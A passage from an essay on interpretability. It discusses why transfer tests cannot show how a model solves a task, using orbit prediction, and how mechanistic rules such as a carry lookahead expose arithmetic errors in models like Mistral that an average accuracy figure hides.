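| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
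| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model that sees two positions of an orbiting body can work out the current acceleration and project the motion one step forward. If it sees a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, which turned out to be more accurate. Both methods are short and general, but only the first would pass a test based on force.

This shows how a model with a sound procedure could fail the orbit test, but it doesn't show that the original model had such a procedure. Liu and colleagues used a simplified task, with one planet and one time step. Their probes show which quantities are present in the model, but don't establish that the model calculates with them. The original model might fit ellipses, use many local rules or do something else.

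A failed transfer test therefore has at least four explanations: the model lacks the general procedure, it has the procedure but the new task doesn't use it, the retraining destroyed it, or the model solves the original task by a different but valid method. A successful test is ambiguous too, as the exploding stars show. Transfer tests measure how useful a model will be as a starting point for new work, which may be what a scientist wants to know. Finding out how the model solved its original task requires examining its internal computations.

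### Finding the errors that an average hides

A rule that predicts where a model will fail is useful even if we haven't settled what kind of mechanism it belongs to. Mistral gets the first digit right in about 97% of two-number sums. In a random test of 100 sums, about ten would have tens digits that add up to 9, and Mistral would get two or three of those wrong, which a tester might dismiss as noise. Someone who knew the lookahead rule would test 100 sums whose tens digits add up to 9 and see about 26 errors.

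A real task can consist almost entirely of difficult sums. Suppose a shop uses the model to check that pairs of payments add up to a round total, such as 147 + 253 = 400. If two numbers that don't end in 0 add up to a multiple of 100, their units digits add up to 10 and their tens digits add up to 9. Mistral got 77% of first digits right on sums with this pattern. Nearly every sum the shop checks would have it, so the 97% average would be badly misleading.

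Beckmann and colleagues' analysis of the taxi model is useful in the same way. They found that the position signal is weakest after at least 60 moves, when the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Only 0.1% of positions in the training routes meet both conditions, so a test on similar routes would include almost none. The share was 5.4% in the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map.

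These predictions are specific to a model and its format. A tester who tried Mistral's difficult sums on Llama 3-8B would find no errors with three-digit numbers and would have to test the boundary between tokens instead. Knowing which rules a model has is also not enough. Nikankin and colleagues could not predict Llama's errors from the number of heuristics that applied. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimate of a sum has to be within 5 of the right answer, but nobody has measured which sums fall outside that range. The lookahead rule predicts errors well because it specifies the inputs for which it has too little information.
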